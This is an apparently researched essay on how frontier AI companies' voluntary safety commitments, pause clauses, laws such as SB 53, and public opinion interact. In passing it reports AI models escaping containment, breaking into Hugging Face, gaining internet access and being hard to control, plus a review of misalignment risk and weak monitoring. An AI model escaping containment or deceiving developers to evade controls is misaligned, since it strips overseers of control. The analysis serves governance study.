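All three leading developers have made some of their restraint depend on their rivals, although a capability threshold seems to commit a company regardless of what others do. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy models with "High" capability until "the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model without protections "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

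In February 2025, in the second edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry and noted that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Two months later, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also still protect its models better than that rival does.

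Anthropic changed its position in stages, as the dates show.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
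| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its requirements after a rival's unsafe release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces the general promise to pause with promises that depend on rivals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Makes clear that it may still choose to pause in other cases |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows the definition of the models to which the promises apply |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Is rewriting its framework |

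Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it does at least as well as they do. If one competitor merely adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

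"Highly capable" describes a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI that doubles the pace of progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the definition excludes periods when AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. The company presents this as a clearer definition of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. As a result, the two promises to delay apply later than they otherwise might.

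Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if they all held back, but any company that did so alone would lose. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic also wrote that no rival had yet put it in this position. It loosened its promise because it expected others to race ahead, much as Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban in peacetime because they feared a war.

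*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, argues that people misread the earlier versions as "binding ourselves to the mast". It notes that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. This is accurate but incomplete, because the default has changed. The earlier versions required the company to stop unless it publicly invoked an exception, whereas the new one requires it to stop only after it finds evidence about all its competitors.

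The reaction to Anthropic's change to its safety promise is some evidence that a norm existed. Jurkovich looks for blame as a sign of a norm, Finnemore and Sikkink look for justification, and both are present here. PC Gamer, a magazine for video game players, ran the headline *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But the blame was for breaking a promise the company had made voluntarily, and companies that had never made one attracted much less blame.

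### When such clauses lead to a joint halt

A clause that depends on what rivals do is a threshold in Granovetter's sense, except that the company has written it down. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, are all training models they cannot show to be safe, and each will halt once it has seen a certain number of the others halt.

| Case | Thresholds of A, B, C, D | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
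| A keeps an unconditional promise | 0, 1, 2, 3 | All training | All four halt |
| A waits for all its rivals | 3, 1, 2, 3 | All training | Nobody halts |
| A waits, but a summit arranges a joint start | 3, 1, 2, 3 | All halted | The halt holds |
| A keeps its promise, but nobody can verify a halt | 0, 1, 2, 3 | All training | Only A halts |

In the top row, A's halt brings in B, the two of them bring in C, and the three bring in D. In the next row, A has rewritten its policy so that it halts only after others do. B, C and D have the same policies as before, but all of them keep training. One company's unconditional promise to halt, or its decision to drop that promise, can therefore affect much more of the industry than the company's own share. This counts against Anthropic's argument that a solitary pause would only let careless developers set the pace, but only if other companies have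 low thresholds. If B, C and D would never halt first or second, A would have lost its position by keeping its old promise, and nobody else would have joined it.

Clauses that make a company's halt depend on its rivals can sustain a halt, even though they could not have started it. If all four companies stop at once, each sees that the other three have stopped, and none has a reason to resume. This is the strongest argument for such clauses, since a company that refuses to go first can still be a reliable partner once somebody arranges a common date for stopping. The halt also requires a way for the companies to check that the others have stopped training. Without one, every company except A sees no halts and continues. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for this missing means of verification.

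The problem gets worse if a fifth developer, E, will never stop. If D insists that all of its rivals halt, then A, B and C halt while D continues alongside E. If all four insist on this, none of them halts, even if they try to start together. The outcome then depends heavily on whether D regards E as a relevant competitor. Anthropic's wording covers only companies that have built a highly capable model or will soon build one, so a developer that is years behind cannot spoil the agreement.

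Anthropic's clause about being in the lead works differently, because halting uses up the lead that permits the halt. Suppose company A leads by six months and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. If its rivals continue at their old pace, A can halt for four months. That is enough for safety work that takes three months, but A would resume before finishing work that takes nine. If the nearest rival also halts, A's lead shrinks more slowly or not at all, so A can halt for longer. The clause therefore allows a short delay at a critical time, and whether the delay becomes longer depends on whether the thresholds of the companies behind lead them to halt too.

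OpenAI moved towards a joint commitment with its rivals during 2026. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival companies, though agreement with them looked difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want all the leading developers to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to go past it. Until these are settled, a company cannot tell whether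 a rival has complied, so the proposal does not yet let any company count more of its rivals as committed.

### Critical adopters and what moves them

The critical adopters of a norm about stopping, like the critical states of a treaty, are those that could soon build the dangerous model themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come first. Meta and xAI have the money and computing power to replace any of the three that halted. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also critical, because American companies are likely to cite them as the reason for not waiting. Naver and G42 could adopt or abandon a policy without much effect on anybody else's decision. A norm about outside testing has more critical adopters, since a company well behind the leaders can still release a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

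Staff can lower a company's threshold because the best researchers are scarce and can leave. Altman's remarks about a pause followed resignations at OpenAI and public warnings from former researchers. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted version of its risk reports and protects those who report a breach of the policy, so its staff can find out whether it keeps its word. But a company that halts development can also lose researchers who would rather work on the next model elsewhere.

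Investors usually make a developer less willing to halt unless others do too, because halting alone puts their money at risk and a joint halt does not. Safety measures are already a burden for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Three weeks later, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. An investor with stakes in several developers has less to lose, since a halt at one sends customers to another. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

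Insurers have sometimes spread safety standards through an industry. American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, and manufacturers wanted its approval because their customers' insurers wanted it. An insurer could similarly demand outside testing before covering an AI developer. So far, some insurers have instead excluded AI from general liability policies, which leaves the developer with the risk but gives it no standard to meet. Losses from a catastrophe would exceed what any insurer could pay, so insurance suits the testing norm better than the stopping norm.

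Business customers care about reliability and leaks, and many would welcome outside tests, but they have little reason to ask a supplier to stop training. A halt doesn't interrupt the service they already pay for, though, and they would notice it only when a rival offered something better.

Open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, do the most to undermine clauses that depend on what rivals do. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include measures to prevent theft of the model, and an open release gives away what those measures protect. If another developer openly released a dangerous model, OpenAI's clause could allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards in that area, and the reason would remain even if the other developer regretted the release, because it can't be undone. A single company can therefore permanently loosen the policies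 of several others. That gives the makers of the strongest open models, many of them Chinese, more influence over the norm than their place in the race would suggest.

### First step towards regulation, or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary safety policies think these policies make it easier to pass laws later. Lawmakers need a text to work from, and companies that already follow a practice have less reason to fight a law requiring it. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that, in general, a standard is voluntary until policymakers refer to it in a regulation. METR's survey prints passages of the Californian law and the European code beside the company policies, and they are clearly similar. The European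 code, for example, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI's change of mind also fits this account. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The escape of its models the month before is the more obvious cause. Still, a company that already bears the burden of a safety policy gains when the law puts the same burden on its rivals, and a law would provide the common starting date in the example above.

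Critics such as Kayser-Bril expect voluntary rules to replace binding ones, because politicians can point to them when they want to avoid a fight with the industry. California, New York and the EU all legislated after the companies had published their policies, which counts against this prediction. But the voluntary policies may still have weakened the binding rules. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk. The legislature thus adopted the form of the voluntary policies and left the most important choice to the developers. Nobody can say whether it would have set the thresholds itself without company policies to copy.

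Both arguments imply that the content of the early policies matters a great deal, because lawmakers copy it, but they differ on what happens to the demanding parts. The promise to pause was the most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and by 2026 the company had withdrawn it in its general form. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their own safety policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law, so a regulator who enforces those documents may be unable to enforce what remains of the promise.

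## How a commitment becomes routine inside an AI company

A published safety policy shows what a company has promised, but not what its engineers do day to day. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute internalization, the last stage of a norm's life cycle, to professional training and habit. But they wrote about states and say little about how a promise reaches the people who have to keep it. Scholars of human rights, law and organisations have studied that step more closely, and they disagree about what happens to promises made for show.

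### What becomes of a promise made for show

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), by the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a five-phase "spiral" through which governments that jail, torture or kill their opponents can come to respect human rights. At first, a government represses people and hardly anyone abroad notices. Once campaigners publicise the abuses, it denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners, to regain aid or quieten its critics. Later it accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties, writes them into domestic law, gives citizens a way to complain, and describes its duties in the same terms to every audience. It follows the norm out of habit only in the last phase.

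Leaders tend to underestimate the effect of the concessions because they think words commit them to little. But once a government has admitted that torture is wrong, it can argue only about whether it tortures, and the prisoners it releases can organise others. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink call this self-entrapment. It can fail if a government returns to repression when foreign attention fades, or accepts the norm in full while its police go on beating prisoners.

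Later versions of the model include companies. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, distinguish commitment (accepting a norm as binding) from compliance (sustained conduct that fits it). Statistical studies have found that ratifying a treaty does not in itself lead to compliance, and some researchers found worse abuses afterwards. Risse and Börzel expect compliance to depend partly on what an actor has to lose. Shell lost a lot of revenue when campaigners organised a boycott over its conduct in Nigeria, because its customers cared about human rights. Control matters too. A central government can usually stop its army from torturing more easily than it can stop local police forces, which answer to other authorities.

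The legal scholar Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, divides the process into interaction, interpretation and internalization. Campaigners, officials and judges meet in some forum, argue about what a rule means, and work the answer into domestic law and official routine. Koh gives the example of seatbelts, which Americans hardly used until police began handing out tickets, insurers offered better terms and public campaigns promoted them. Regulators also added seatbelts to the standards for building cars, so cars now make a noise until the driver buckles up. Koh's children, who grew up with these changes, regard wearing a seatbelt as part of being a law-abiding person.

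The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations set up safety departments and personnel offices largely because respectable organisations are expected to have them. A company without a safety programme risks being accused of negligence, whether or not such programmes prevent accidents. Rules adopted for this reason often get in the way of the work, so managers decouple the two by setting vague goals, leaving the details to professionals and turning inspection into a ritual. In their example, hospitals avoid collecting figures on how many patients they cure. Outsiders usually go along with this because trusting an organisation is easier than checking it.

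Meyer and Rowan think this arrangement is stable, whereas Risse, Ropp and Sikkink think campaigners can push a government out of it. But Meyer and Rowan also observed that people who join an organisation with a ceremonial structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, which brings the two accounts closer together. A safety team that a company created for its reputation may therefore contain people who believe in the job, and what happens to the policy may depend on how much power they have.

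### How to tell habit from display

Koh describes a driver doing 100 miles an hour who slows to 60 on seeing a police car. The driver then complies with the speed limit but doesn't obey it in Koh's sense, which requires keeping to it even when nobody is watching. The other accounts suggest further tests that can be adapted to AI companies.

| What to observe | Sign of habit | Sign of display |
|---|---|---|
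| Conduct that outsiders can't see | The same care with models that only staff use | Care only with public releases |
| A rise in the cost of the rule | The company bears the cost | The company rewrites the rule |
| What leaders tell different audiences | The same account for investors, lawmakers and staff | An account that changes with the listener |
| A breach | The company admits it and repairs the cause | The company denies it or redefines the rule |
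| Inspection | Inspectors can look at the work itself | Inspectors see only documents |
| Authority to stop a project | Somebody outside the project can use it | The leaders who want the launch can overrule anyone |

The most informative test is whether a company keeps following a rule as it becomes harder to follow, since a company will follow an easy rule whether or not it has become routine. All the tests can mislead when a company wants to comply but can't. The original spiral model didn't account for governments that wanted to comply but lacked the officials to do it, so later versions added capacity-building. An AI company can be in the same position if nobody knows how to show that its AI model is safe.

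### Scoring the companies' promises

The most systematic study of whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and answered each question for 16 companies. They counted only what the companies had disclosed themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

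The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership may have taught them good practice, but they are also large companies with the staff to document what they do. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 scored zero.

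A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also get one. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard weights suits them poorly. A high score is also ambiguous, because decoupled organisations are good at publishing documents. The study gives better evidence about the design of the commitments. Many were too vague for anyone to say what would fulfil them, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance after six months, what they did to meet each commitment and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

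The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. Its fourth edition, published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the evidence, which the institute had gathered up to 3 June from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades, and the averages for four areas appear here beside the overall result.

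| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
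| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers their plans, research and internal controls for much more capable systems. This pattern could result from decoupling, or from existential safety being an unsolved problem. The reviewers found clearer signs of decoupling elsewhere. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety, but their commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflicted with those assurances.

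AI companies have a mixed record of keeping commitments when doing so hurts their business. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The same four companies also gradually gave up their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and its willingness to lose the contract is stronger evidence of a norm than a written commitment.

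That rule is also hard to supervise. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible part in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use broke none of the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Risse and Börzel's point about control implies that rules about training should be easier to make routine than rules about use, because a developer manages its own training runs but its customers decide what to do with the finished model.

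The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement demanding a prohibition, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The latest edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so if a company's grade fell since the previous edition, a harder test may be part of the reason. The grades are most useful for comparing companies within one edition, but the specific findings about who can stop a launch are more useful than the grades.

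### OpenAI's pauses

The evidence for the index stops in early June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On 20 September the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

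OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the procedures that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

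The September pause is evidence of internalization. OpenAI stopped without waiting for rivals, although AI companies often argue that none of them can stop alone. The new procedures also resemble Koh's noisy car, since the training system has no internet connection even if an engineer forgets the rule about internet access. And the review before internal use covers conduct that outsiders can't see, where a company acting for show would do less.

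There are also reasons for doubt. OpenAI paused for eleven days, and a halt that short is much easier to accept than one that lets a rival take the lead. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after the July breach, so it may have paused because it was being watched. A second pause a month after the first suggests that the repairs made in August were not enough. OpenAI itself decided when each pause should end, and the July index had found that its leaders could overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. Better evidence will come the next time someone wants to halt a training run over a problem that outsiders don't know about.

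### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

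Meyer and Rowan would expect a company that cared only about appearances to avoid close inspection. Anthropic gave METR examples that it withheld from the public, and METR then published an unflattering verdict. This is good evidence that outside review has become more than a ceremony at Anthropic.

The review's contents point the other way. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such a gap between the public account and actual practice is a form of decoupling, even if nobody intended it. The conclusion about capabilities is more worrying, because a company whose safety depends on its models' limits will become less safe as those models improve, even if its staff follow every procedure. Part of the problem is capacity, since Anthropic can't routinely run a test that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's policy allows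 for this with a promise to stop in some circumstances, but those depend largely on its rivals.

### Staff who doubt that release is safe

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only.

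News reports are a weaker measure of opinion than a survey, but this one offers some evidence of the stage the norms have reached. Finnemore and Sikkink expect people to stop discussing a norm once they have internalized it. Nobody at these companies seems to have argued for selling a dangerous model, so the duty not to release one may be close to settled among staff. They still dispute whether the danger is a reason to stop training, so that norm remains at the stage of persuasion, even among people who take the risks seriously.

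Keeping a model internal would satisfy the more settled norm while avoiding the contested one, but customers and independent testers would not be able to examine the model. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither answer commits the company to anything. If either company holds back a model while a rival sells something comparable, it will have shown that it follows the norm even when it could lose sales. Releasing a model over the objections of the staff who tested it would show that the stated norm was only for show.

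### How law fixes a voluntary rule

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three sets of rules now do so in part.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
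| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet duties in the AI Act that have applied since August 2025 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; use outside evaluators in many cases; report serious incidents | Under the Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

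When a voluntary rule becomes law, a company has to keep some framework in force, so it can no longer drop the subject altogether. Under SB 53 it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of public justification as evidence of a norm. The law also specifies who receives reports. In California they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whereas a company that made the same promise voluntarily would have to decide whom to tell.

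SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. This gives lawyers and managers a reason to check that engineers do what the framework promises, but also a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to breach. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

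What companies must report also depends on a law's definitions. SB 53's "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An escape that hurts nobody, like the one in July, may fall outside this definition. Campaigners who want companies to report warning signs as well as disasters would need a broader one.

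Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show this in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models that breach the Act, so the code can keep the flexibility of a voluntary standard without needing penalties of its own.

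The American government has made testing before release close to a requirement, largely without new legislation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days. OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting told the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

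*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that deadline and describes three federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Congress has passed none of them, so much of the testing norm in the United States still rests on executive decisions that another administration could reverse, as successive presidents did with one another's landmine policies.

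### Who keeps the rule inside the company

Laws and policies still depend on people inside the company to apply them. Safety teams are the obvious people to do this, but they depend on the leaders they are supposed to restrain. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Company leaders would find it harder to deprive a safety team of resources if it had its own budget and a guaranteed share of computing power.

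Boards can outlast any team, and they can dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority, but employees and investors did not accept its decision. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company elects most of the board. Nobody has yet seen such a board block a major model against its executives' wishes. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's leadership.

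Whistleblower channels let staff report a breach that managers would prefer to ignore. It is hard to tell from the written rules whether anyone dares to use them. Meta's policy scored reasonably well in the index, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and reviewers also found other suppression of dissent. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel. The protection is most useful for matters that only insiders know about, such as a test result that managers left out of a report.

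Outside evaluators can notice problems that staff are too cautious to raise, but the companies usually choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and other economists published in 2013, shows how much this can affect what auditors report. Factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The new American deadline for hiring auditors would be more effective with similar safeguards, since a developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

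Engineering standards work best when they are built into the equipment, like a car's warning sound. OpenAI's central halt system is an example. Safety cases are less reliable because they depend on people writing them honestly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company whose previous models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption.

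Routine can also make a bad practice seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and found that NASA had seen damage to its booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. AI developers face a similar danger with minor escapes and odd behaviour in tests, which is a reason to have somebody outside the team decide which anomalies matter.

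Professional training might guard against this if AI research were a profession like medicine or engineering. Doctors swear an oath, and engineers in Canada receive an iron ring at a ceremony that reminds them of their duty to the public. There is little evidence that such rituals alone change conduct. A licence does more, because a professional body can revoke it and the law reserves certain work for licence holders. If a licensed engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, the employer has to find another licensed engineer, who would risk their own licence by agreeing. If an AI researcher refuses to train a model, the employer can replace them with someone who doesn't object.

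Licensing AI researchers would be difficult. Most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence, and software engineers have shown little interest in getting one. The national body that sets American engineering licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. A licensing exam also needs an agreed body of knowledge to test, and METR's review suggests that the field does not yet have one for showing that a powerful model is safe. A narrower rule could require a named person to sign each safety case and answer for it personally, much as American law requires a company's chief executive and finance director to certify its accounts. The rule would apply to very few people and give them a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

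## Public opinion and its effect on companies and governments

AI laws, audits and licences depend on politicians being willing to impose them, and in a democracy politicians have some reason to follow their voters. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but very few say the issue decides their vote.

### What the polls find

The polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent chose "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans.

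About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of his handling of AI. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

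The widest international comparisons are older and cover AI in daily life, so they are a weak guide to opinion on frontier development. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 34 percent of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about 50 percent in the United States and Italy and 16 percent in South Korea. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the American government faces more public pressure for restraint than the Chinese government does.

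### How wording and sponsorship change the answer

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent also said that AI was developing too fast, but the questions differ, so the matching figures are a coincidence.

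Only 5 percent of respondents to the institute's poll supported the status quo, which the poll described as unregulated development. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, presented this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who was undecided or would have been content with modest rules.

Pollsters have known for decades that small changes of wording matter. In 1941 Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54 percent of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75 percent of the second would not allow them. Forbidding sounds harsher than not allowing, although the result is the same. People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters read to them. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser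 found that 60 percent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. When they reversed the statement for a similar group, 57 percent agreed that social conditions were more to blame.

The institute's finding is closer to "not allow" than to "forbid". It also includes a condition few people would reject and leaves out the possible downsides of a delay. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can agree without giving anything up. The CBS result suggests support falls when a question is about stopping AI altogether, though a person could consistently want ordinary AI development to slow down and superintelligence to wait.

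Sponsors, whether campaigners or industry groups, choose the questions and can leave unwelcome results unpublished. Their polls are still useful for comparing answers within one survey. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 percent of British adults favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than people. Independent polls confirm that most Americans want slower development and human control, but they are weaker evidence that most want a prohibition.

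### A low priority for voters

A majority opinion has little influence if the people who hold it vote on other issues. In July 2026 Pew asked registered voters, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of living came first, at 15 percent, and that AI was not among the issues named by at least 4 percent.

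AI remained a low priority for voters in the November elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the economy came first, named by about four in ten voters, and the state of democracy second, named by about three in ten. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

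When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Questions about the single most important issue probably understate concern about AI, because somebody who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may answer "cost of living". Those questions do measure what a politician risks by doing nothing, and on AI that risk is still small. Neither party has claimed the issue. Pew found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, a far higher share than on any of the other eleven subjects it asked about.

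### What people think that others think

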